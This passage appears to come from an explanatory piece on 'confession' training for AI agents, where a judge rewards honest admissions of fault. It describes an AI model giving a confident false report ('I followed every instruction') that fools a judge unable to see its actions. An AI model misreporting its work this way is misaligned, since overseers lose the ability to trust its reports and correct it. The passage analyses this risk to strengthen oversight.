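A confession doesn't prevent the behaviour it reports, and it can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't noticed. If an agent wrongly believes it selected March 30, its confession will repeat the error.

The reward for honesty also comes from a judge, which must distinguish true confessions from false ones. If admitting a fault is the easiest way to satisfy the judge, training should make the model more honest. But if the judge can't see what the model did, a false claim such as "I followed every instruction", stated confidently, may satisfy it just as well, and the confession can then mislead the judge as the original explanation could. Developers therefore need to compare a sample of confessions, including some that report no problems, with a record that the model can't alter.
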